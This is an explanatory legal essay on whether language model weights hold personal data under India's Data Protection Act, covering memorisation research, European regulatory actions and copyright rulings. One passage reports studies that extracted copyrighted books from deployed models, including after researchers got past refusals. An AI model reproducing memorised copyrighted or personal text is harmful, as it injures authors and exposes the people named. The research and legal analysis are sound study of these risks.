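A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt can mislead. Researchers who have the weights can instead calculate the probability of the exact continuation. For a text z with a prompt of a tokens and a continuation of j tokens, it is

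$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The product shrinks quickly. If the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 30%, the whole continuation would have a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁶, and even at 90% per token it would be only about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost never reaches that average for a long passage unless it has memorised the text.

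Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, even the lower figure would be a billion tokens. These averages do not show whether a model has memorised any particular document, which is what matters to Meera.

### Extraction from open and deployed models

Cooper and colleagues measured individual works, testing 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time, which gave roughly 27,000 overlapping samples for *The Great Gatsby*.

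Most of the models had not memorised most of the 200 books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, which an average across all the books would not show. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly perfect copy.

Companies usually put safeguards between users and a deployed model, and outsiders cannot see its token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books by supplying a short opening passage and then repeatedly asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, to rule out chance resemblance. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

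| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after the researchers got past the models' refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and recovered nothing.

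GPT-4.1 may have memorised more than 4% of the book despite its low score. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and starting from later chapters could bring out other memorised text. A refusal or an output filter can therefore hide what the weights hold. A developer cannot show that its model contains nothing about Meera merely by showing that its assistant declines to answer questions about her.

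These studies show that weights can hold training text. They are much weaker evidence that weights hold private individuals' data, because people quote and copy famous books all over the web, whereas a stranger may have posted Meera's address only once.

### Facts about a person

A model can reveal Meera's address without reproducing any sentence from the post that contained it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) uses the term associative memorisation for cases where someone can recover a personal detail from related information, such as the person's name. This matters more for data protection than verbatim recall, because the Act protects information about people whatever the wording.

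Memorization of personal details is also harder to prove, because many of them are short and predictable. A model is very unlikely to match thirty-eight consecutive words by accident, but if a company builds its e-mail addresses from employees' first names, a model that has never seen Meera's address can guess it. A correct ten-digit mobile number is better evidence because it is very hard to guess. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* therefore controls for cues in the prompt that could help a model guess.

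A fair test for Meera would compare the probability the model gives her real address with the probability it gives other Pune addresses after the same question. It should also repeat the question with other people's names, in case the model gives everyone in Pune the same well-known street. A developer can run this test directly on its weights, but Meera can only ask the assistant questions, and many people may share her name.

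Evidence from fine-tuning is more relevant to her chats. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that larger models could reveal more personal details even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the number of details the researchers could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion weights, but not from models with 8 to 12 billion. Repetition did not always lead to memorisation. Personal details in document headers were among the most frequent text in one dataset, but the models memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

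A developer cannot tell whether its model has memorised a chat just by counting how often the chat appeared in training. The size of the training steps and the design of the model also matter, and the developer controls both.

The same study also compared seven languages and found clear differences in how much personal data the researchers could extract, even though the models had the same training data. An earlier multilingual study, described in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that within groups of similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text. If this holds for Indian languages, a post about Meera in Marathi could be easier to recover than the same post in English, and developers that test only in English might miss this.

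### The European disagreement

European regulators have already argued over whether a model is personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper concluding that language models do not store personal data. According to the paper, training breaks sentences into tokens, and the weights record relationships between those tokens, not statements about a person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people must exercise their rights over the system's inputs and outputs, though data protection law still governs training.

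Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023. Nolte and colleagues, who disagree with both regulators, say the Danish authority compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregated conclusions.

Comparing a model to a statistical report works for most of what the model learns. A model that has read thousands of wedding announcements can write one without holding any couple's details. The comparison fails for memorised text, because a reader could not reconstruct a chapter of a British novel from a statistical report on British novels. The argument that tokens mean little alone has a similar weakness, because the same is true of the small units that make up any digital text. What matters is whether the system can put them back in the right order.

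A defender of the Hamburg view could reply that extraction requires deliberate effort, but how much depends on the facts. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $2.44 to recover three-quarters of a Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defender could also reply that a recovered string only becomes information about someone when the system generates it. That argument would also apply to an encrypted file, which is unreadable until someone enters the key, and encryption does not normally stop a file from containing personal data.

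In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a middle position in Opinion 28/2024. It declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and asked regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- that someone could directly extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
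- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The test is about risk, so a model does not fail it just because extraction is conceivable. The opinion also covers the legal grounds for training and the effects of unlawful training.

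Nolte and colleagues argue that language models which memorise identifiable data are themselves personal data. They point out that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR, so an MP3 recording of a person can be personal data even though nobody can read the file. They also compare weights to pseudonymised records, which remain personal data even though linking them to someone requires additional information. They say a model falls outside the GDPR only if nobody can use it to single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them, which they call a very high bar.

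Their conclusion is strong for models from which people can be shown to extract personal data, but less convincing for language models in general, where it relies on the fact that models memorise something. In their demonstration, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed a sentence about the surname of the US president with "Trump". They chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone else, but a president's name appears in the training text far more often than Meera's.

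The Board's approach fits the evidence best because it allows for large differences between models and for the fact that weights can contain personal data. Its weakness is that it assesses each model as a whole, so one memorised phone number could make the entire model personal data without showing whether it contains anyone else's.

### Two copyright rulings

Courts in copyright cases have faced a similar question about whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a German court and an English court gave opposite answers.

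GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, arguing that the model's parameters stored them. OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich*. OpenAI's reply is close to the Hamburg regulator's argument.

The Munich Regional Court rejected it on 11 November, finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of the model, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Users had obtained large parts of them almost word for word with simple prompts. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated memorisation in the model and the chatbot's output as separate acts of reproduction. The court also held that Germany's exception for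 text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model itself.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the UK by making the model available there. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article" under the relevant law (University of London, *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, 2026). But it found that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (quoted in Sidley, *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*).

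The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* reports that Getty did not argue that the model was or included a copy of its photographs. Getty argued that the statute did not require such a copy. The London judge therefore did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's, and the two courts examined different kinds of model. Neither court's reasoning establishes a general rule on whether weights store works.

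Both cases are under appeal. The Munich case is before the city's Higher Regional Court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported at the end of July that the appeal was still open. On 31 July the Munich regional court ruled largely for GEMA in a separate case against the music generator Suno, and that ruling is also subject to appeal. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the English judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the "infringing copy" point. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. There are no reports of a judgment yet.

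American courts have not decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it memorised. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it in a straightforward way. They find this approach unsatisfying as policy.

### How far the copyright reasoning carries over

An Indian court could borrow the Munich court's method, under which the weights contain a text in some form if simple prompts reliably produce it and chance cannot explain the match. That reasoning would fit the Act's word "representation" well. The test would also have the advantage of not treating every trace of a training document as personal data.

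The rest of the comparison with copyright is weaker, because copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts, while data protection is mostly concerned with facts. A model that outputs Meera's address in different words from the stranger's post copies nobody's expression but still gives out data about her. So a finding that the weights contain no copy of the post would not settle whether they contain her address.

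GEMA's evidence also does not fully carry over to personal data. GEMA could rely on long passages of distinctive lyrics, but one correct date of birth proves little because it is so short. A court applying the Act would need repeated tests and comparisons with the model's answers about other people.

The Munich court dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Under India's Act, however, an inaccurate statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. If an assistant consistently states that Meera has a criminal record when she does not, its developer could not defend itself by pointing out that no training document contained that statement.

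### If the weights hold no personal data

If the Data Protection Board of India accepted the Hamburg view, storing a model, copying it or publishing its weights would not be processing under the Act, even if the developer had trained it on data it had no right to use. When Meera withdrew consent, the developer would have to exclude her chats from future training, but it could keep using the model it had already fine-tuned on them.

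The developer would still have duties over what the model produces. If the model gives Meera's address in an answer, that answer is digital text about her, and generating it and sending it to a user are processing. Section 4 would require a legal ground for this processing unless the public-data exclusion applied. An output filter that reliably blocked the answer would solve the problem, because the stored weights would no longer matter.

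### If the weights hold what a user can extract

The functional reading has more demanding consequences, but it is also the better reading of the definitions, since the Act does not require data to be readable by people or stored in one place. The Act also lacks the GDPR's reference to means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone, so a literal reading might cover information that only an expert could recover with great effort or expense. A court would probably add a practical limit, because otherwise weights would count as personal data about people whose details nobody could realistically obtain.

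Storage counts as processing, so after 13 May 2027 the developer would need a ground under section 4 for as long as it kept a model from which users could extract Meera's address. Publishing the weights would count as sharing her data. Any company that downloaded the weights and decided how to use them would become a data fiduciary, even if it did not know that Meera existed.

If a user withdraws consent to the use of her chats, section 6(5) protects only the training run that took place before she withdrew it, not storing and running the model afterwards. Section 8(7) would then require the developer to erase any personal data in the weights, as well as the copies in the corpus and logs, however technically difficult that is.

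Extraction could also count as a data breach. Section 2(u) defines a breach to include unauthorised processing or accidental disclosure that compromises the confidentiality of personal data. If an outsider recovered private details from a model, the developer might have to notify the Board and each affected person under section 8(6), but it would often be unable to identify those people.

The Act's duties apply to data about particular people, so a court should ask what the weights contain about Meera as well as whether the model as a whole is anonymous. The answer will probably differ between her five records. The estimates below are inferred from the studies, which did not test records like hers.

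| Record | How likely the weights are to hold it | Consequence if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Her blog post | Low, unless other sites copied it | None for her own data, which the public-data exclusion covers |
| The newspaper article | Moderate if many sites carried the story, otherwise low | The developer has no ground for storing it in the weights, unless an exemption applies |
| Her entry as a company director | Higher, because commercial directories repeat such entries | Probably none, if the law required publication |
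| Her home address | Low if a stranger posted it once | The developer has no ground, and disclosure could harm her |
| Her chats with the assistant | Depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model | She can withdraw consent and require erasure |

The record that the model is most likely to have memorised is therefore one that the Act probably does not protect.

Weights also don't record where a fact came from, which the public-data exclusion depends on. Suppose Meera's blog and the newspaper both mention that she moved to Pune in 2019, and the model repeats it. Nobody could tell whether the model learned this from the blog, the newspaper or both. The developer would argue that the exclusion applies because she published the fact herself, which seems right. It couldn't make that argument about a fact that appeared only in the newspaper.

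Meera would struggle to prove any of this on her own, because she sees only the assistant's answers after any filters. The Board could use its inspection powers to make the developer test its weights for her address and hand over the results. Without such an order, a developer that never tests its model for information about private people will have no evidence that the weights contain any.

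## What European regulators have required of model developers

European regulators began acting against chatbots in February 2023, well before any of them had decided whether a model's weights can be personal data. Since then they have blocked services, fined companies and pressed developers to add notices and opt-outs. No European authority is known to have ordered a developer to delete or retrain a general-purpose model.

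India's Data Protection Board can learn more from these cases about remedies than about the underlying law, because the GDPR gives developers a ground for training that the Act lacks and gives people named in scraped text rights that the Act does not.

### Grounds and rights under the GDPR

The GDPR covers public personal data, so a developer that copies a web page about a woman in Munich needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 to process her data. Article 14 also requires the developer to inform her, even though it has never dealt with her. It can skip this notice if giving it would take disproportionate effort, but European regulators read that exception narrowly.

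Consent is only one of the six grounds, and none ranks above the others. For scraped text, developers usually rely on legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, explains how regulators should apply its three-part test to AI models:

1. The developer must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
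2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. If a model built without personal data would do the job equally well, the developer fails the test.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

A chatbot developer can usually show a legitimate interest. Balancing that interest against people's rights is harder, and much of it depends on what people could reasonably expect. Regulators look at whether the data was public, which site it came from, what privacy settings the site offered, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether she knew her data was online. Most of these factors would weigh against a developer that used a stranger's forum post about Meera.

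Safeguards improve a developer's position only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include not scraping websites that refuse crawlers, leaving out sources that could expose people to abuse, and letting anyone opt out before training starts.

When a developer relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object for reasons connected with her particular situation. The developer must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The right to object is weaker than the right to withdraw consent, which requires no reasons, but anyone can use it, including people who had never heard of the developer.

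Article 17 of the GDPR entitles a person to have a company erase her data when, among other grounds, the company no longer needs it, she withdraws consent, she successfully objects, or the company processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties, legal claims and some research. Unlike section 12 of the Indian Act, Article 17 applies even if she never consented to the processing.

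Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, with a few exceptions. One covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice requires that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A default setting that the person never noticed would fail that test, but it might be enough under section 3(c)(ii) of the Indian Act. The European exception also has less effect than the Indian one, because it lifts only the Article 9 ban and the developer still needs a ground under Article 6.

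The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Any large web crawl contains information about someone's health or religion, so the ruling, applied literally, would forbid almost every training corpus. The European Data Protection Board repeated the ruling in its opinion but did not work out the consequences for models.

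Suppose Meera lived in Munich and the developer offered its assistant there.

| Record | In Pune, under the Act | In Munich, under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Her blog post | Outside the Act | The developer needs a ground, and she can object |
| The newspaper article | The developer needs consent or an exemption, and she has no right to request erasure | Legitimate interests may suffice, but she can object and seek erasure |
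| Her entry as a company director | Probably outside the Act | Legitimate interests probably suffice, though she can still object |
| Her home address | The developer has no ground, but she can only complain | The balance probably favours her, and she can demand erasure |
| Her chats with the assistant | The developer needs consent to train | Consent, or possibly legitimate interests with an opt-out |

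These are estimates because the European balancing test depends on the facts of each case. For the newspaper article, the GDPR is easier on the developer and more useful to Meera.

### Italy and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the only European fine over ChatGPT's launch. According to its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it opened the inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of a bug in the service on 20 March 2023. Ten days after the bug, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

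On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take measures that included an information campaign in the Italian media. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante's final decision, dated 2 November 2024 and published that December, found that OpenAI had:

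- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach;
- failed to show that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it started;
- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out the campaign ordered in 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. Neither sanction affected the models. The Garante's finding on training was only that OpenAI had not settled on a legal ground in time, which leaves open whether legitimate interests could have supported the training.

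OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to that country's authority when its processing affects several member states. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges.

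The Garante had sent the file on continuing breaches to Ireland, but argued that it could punish those that had ended before that date because the one-stop-shop applied only to continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that if the lead authority changes before a final decision, the case moves to the new one. It added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the merits just to decide who could hear the case. The judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so the finding about training has been neither upheld nor overturned on its merits.

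In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot, no authority can, and any foreign developer could escape pending fines by opening an Irish office. The court's rule is simple to apply, but it works only if the new lead authority can act on the old breaches. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to decide. In March the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal.

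### Italy, Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante first acted against a chatbot in February 2023, when it blocked Replika, a "virtual companion" made by the American company Luka, from processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a legal ground for its processing by the time of the block, had given an inadequate privacy notice and had not checked users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model. As with OpenAI, the fine concerned the company's conduct and left the model in place.

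When the assistant from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, from what sources and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in place in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described the service as effectively excluded from Italy for failing to engage with the GDPR.

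About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek's situation to illustrate the weakness in the Rome ruling. Under that ruling, if DeepSeek opened an office in one member state a month before another state's authority fined it, the fine would be invalid.

Italy's ban gives DeepSeek a reason to cooperate, but it does not help Italians whose details are in the model's weights, because DeepSeek publishes the weights and anyone can still download and run them on their own computers.

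### Ireland with X and Meta

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. So far it has obtained more from developers through negotiation than through formal decisions.

In August 2024 the DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot from its sister company xAI. X had turned on the training setting by default. X agreed to suspend the processing, and the case ended in September when it made that commitment permanent. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used these powers over AI.

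The court never ruled on whether the training was lawful, and X's commitment covered the use of the posts but not the versions of Grok that already existed. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025 and had not published a decision by March 2026.

In June 2024, after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta paused a plan to train its language models on public posts by adults in the EU on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion on AI models, which the board adopted that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier objection form, measures to strip identifying details from the data, and output filters. The DPC neither formally approved nor blocked the plan.

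A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, tried to stop Meta's training a few days before it was due to begin. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction, finding after a summary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The court saw no less intrusive way for Meta to achieve its purpose as effectively, and it gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

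Meta's plan also covered sensitive details about people who had never used its services, such as a friend's illness mentioned in a post. The Cologne court held that the ban on processing such data would apply only after the person asked Meta to remove it, an approach the Court of Justice had developed for search engines. This makes training on public text workable but is difficult to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed datasets. Once training is finished, a developer also cannot remove a fact from a model's weights as easily as a search engine can remove a link.

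The ruling was final in the injunction proceedings, but it does not bind other courts or settle the question under the GDPR. Meta's notices and objection form helped it win in Cologne because the court could weigh them in a balancing test, but under the Indian Act an opt-out would not amount to consent.

### False statements about people

Language models also generate false statements about real people. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5) and gives people a right to have errors corrected (Article 16). Italy's Garante applied these rules in April 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to let people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, have false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

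The privacy group noyb has filed complaints based on the GDPR's accuracy requirement. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date only by also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to the Irish regulator.

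noyb filed the second, more serious complaint in Norway in March 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, such as the number of his children and his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model to stop producing such results. No regulator had issued a decision on either complaint by March 2026.

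An order to adjust the model would be the closest thing yet to compulsory retraining in Europe. It would also be difficult to enforce, because a model may produce the story at issue in one conversation in a thousand. A regulator would have to decide how many answers without the story are enough to show that the developer has complied.

Someone in Holmen's position would have a weaker case in India. The right to correction in section 12 covers only data that the person consented to let the developer process, and a person would not have consented to a false claim that they committed murder. Section 8(3), as published on India Code, may help because it requires a fiduciary to ensure that personal data is accurate if the data is likely to affect a decision about the person or to reach another fiduciary. A letting agency that asks an assistant about Meera plausibly satisfies both conditions. She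 could complain to the Board on that basis, though a startup exempted under section 17(3) would not owe her this duty.

### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

The EDPB has accepted that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it had no right to use. Where partial erasure is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

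Any corrective measure must be proportionate. Regulators weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider what the developer can do itself, so a developer that offers to retrain without the data would have a good argument against deleting the model. So would a developer whose model had memorised a few addresses from a corpus of trillions of words, because destroying a model that millions of people use would be a drastic way to protect a few.

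The EDPB also considered whether unlawful training affects whether a model can lawfully be used later. If the weights still contain personal data and the same developer runs the model, the answer depends on the case, but the original breach counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interests to run the model. If another company runs the model, that company should have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The checks must be more thorough where the risks are greater.

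If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect its use. Regulators can still punish the training itself, but the company can keep the model and profit from it as long as nobody can get the personal data out. This follows because data protection law protects people through their data. The EDPB requires evidence of anonymity, and regulators can treat missing documentation as a breach in its own right.

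The opinion guides regulators, but they have yet to use its strongest remedy on a general-purpose model. The DPC's agreements covered future training, and the Garante's sanctions involved fines, information and access. The Cross-Border Data Forum asks whether the lack of formal decisions reflects procedural constraints, the difficulty of applying old rules to new systems, or political reluctance to appear to harm innovation. It also credits regulators with real changes to products, which matter more to most users than fines.

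Orders to delete models have a precedent outside Europe. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The case shows that a regulator can obtain this remedy, but not that it would be proportionate for a large language model, since a face-recognition model for one app is much cheaper to replace than a foundation model.

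### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The rules that European regulators apply may soon change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, Article 88c of the original version recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and balancing tests. Developers would have had to offer an unconditional right to object.

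Member states at first explicitly opposed the new article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The text now includes the article again, numbered 88bis.

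Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the data omnibus would let companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. On this account, the Council seems to have replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with the ordinary one, which requires the person objecting to give reasons.

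The Council would also allow sensitive data in training sets if the developer did not set out to collect it. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would remove most of the threat that the ruling on mixed datasets poses to web training. It would also expressly recognize suppression as an alternative when deletion is impossible, which neither the current GDPR nor the Indian Act does.

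In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the article would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding, even for people who never dealt with an AI company and for data posted decades ago, and that its references to existing rights add nothing. The group is right that those rights would apply anyway. Its claim that companies would always win is less convincing, because the article rests on Article 6(1)(f), but a regulator may well find it harder to rule against training once the law names training as a legitimate interest.

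By contrast, *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, counts the Commission's version among the package's gains because it removes legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. The report also warns that other parts of the package could bring uncertainty back. The Cologne ruling supports the point about uncertainty in one respect, because a consumer group could still take Meta to court over a plan that Meta had spent a year revising with its regulator.

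The article is not yet law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany's objections were mainly about matters other than AI training, such as the protection of trade secrets. In early October the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Once Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council and Commission, so the main duties under India's Act will probably start before the EU's rules change.

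If the article passes in roughly its present form, European developers will have an express ground for training on scraped text, while developers subject to the Indian Act will still need consent or an exemption. IAMAI, the Indian industry body, is asking for a change in the same direction.

### What the Indian Board could copy

The Board will have counterparts to most of the European remedies, though several come with tighter limits.

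| European measure | Nearest power in the Act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's temporary ban on OpenAI | Interim order, section 28(10) | The Board must already have an inquiry open and must hear the developer first |
| Ireland's agreements with X and Meta | Voluntary undertaking, section 32 | It bars proceedings on the matters it covers |
| Erasure of data or a model | Direction, section 27(2) | The Act does not list what a direction may require |
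| Fines on OpenAI and Luka | Penalty, section 33 | Fixed maximum amounts, and only for significant breaches |
| Italy's exclusion of DeepSeek | Blocking order, section 37 | The government decides, after at least two penalties |
| Compensation under the GDPR | None | |

Italy's Garante opened its OpenAI inquiry after reading the news, but India's Data Protection Board could not do that. Under section 27(1), the Board can act only on a company's breach notification, a data principal's complaint about her own data, a reference from the central or a state government, or a court's direction. A group such as noyb could help a data principal write a complaint, but could not complain about training in general. People rarely know that a developer holds scraped data about them, so a government reference may be the only realistic way to start an inquiry into its use.

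The Board's power to issue "such directions as it may consider necessary" seems wide enough to cover an order to retrain or withdraw a model, or to delete a record from the corpus. But directions must serve the "effective discharge" of the Board's functions, which section 27(1) describes as inquiring into breaches and imposing penalties. The section mentions remedial measures only in connection with data breaches. A developer could argue that the Board may issue directions to help it investigate, but not to make the developer redesign a product. The GDPR avoids this argument because Article 58 expressly empowers regulators to ban processing and order erasure.

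The broader reading is better, because a regulator that could fine a company for holding Meera's address but could not make it delete the address would be failing at its main task. An order to delete a whole model is a harder case. Section 33 requires penalties to be proportionate, and although the Act sets no such test for directions, a court would probably expect one for an order that large. Section 28(8) also forbids the Board to seize equipment if that would disrupt a person's daily functioning, which suggests that Parliament did not want investigations to shut businesses down. The Board could sensibly start with the EDPB's list of factors, since nothing in the Act prevents it from considering them.

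A developer can appeal within 60 days to the telecom tribunal, which should aim to decide within six months. Other courts cannot grant an injunction against the Board's action, although the constitutional courts would keep their powers. The Board can also change or withdraw a direction.

An undertaking like Meta's would be the easiest European remedy for India to copy. The Board could accept a developer's promise to publish a notice, run an objection form, filter outputs and report on the results, and could require the undertaking to be publicised. If the developer breaks the promise, the Board can penalise it up to the maximum for the original breach.

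The risk is that the Board uses undertakings to create a legitimate-interests ground that Parliament left out. In Europe, a notice and an opt-out can help make training lawful. In India they cannot replace consent, but once the Board accepts an undertaking built on them, section 32(4) bars proceedings over its contents. Meera could then lose her complaint about the newspaper article because of an agreement she had no part in. A High Court might hold that the Board cannot accept an undertaking that lets a developer keep breaching the Act, but the section contains no such limit. The Board's legal position would be stronger if it used undertakings to stop processing, as Ireland did with X.

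India's Act sets maximum penalties of ₹50 crore (about €5 million) for breaching the rules on consent or erasure and ₹250 crore (about €25 million) for security failures. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's fine on OpenAI was about three times the Indian maximum for a single breach of the consent or erasure rules.

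The Board could reach a larger total by penalising several breaches separately. A developer that trained on teenagers' chats without proper notice might face ₹200 crore for breaching the duties to children and ₹50 crore for the notice. The Act does not make clear whether training on a million people's data without consent is one breach or a million. One breach seems the more natural reading, since the Schedule sets a maximum for each type of breach and the Board must consider how serious the breach was. The government can raise the maximums by notification to at most twice the original amounts.

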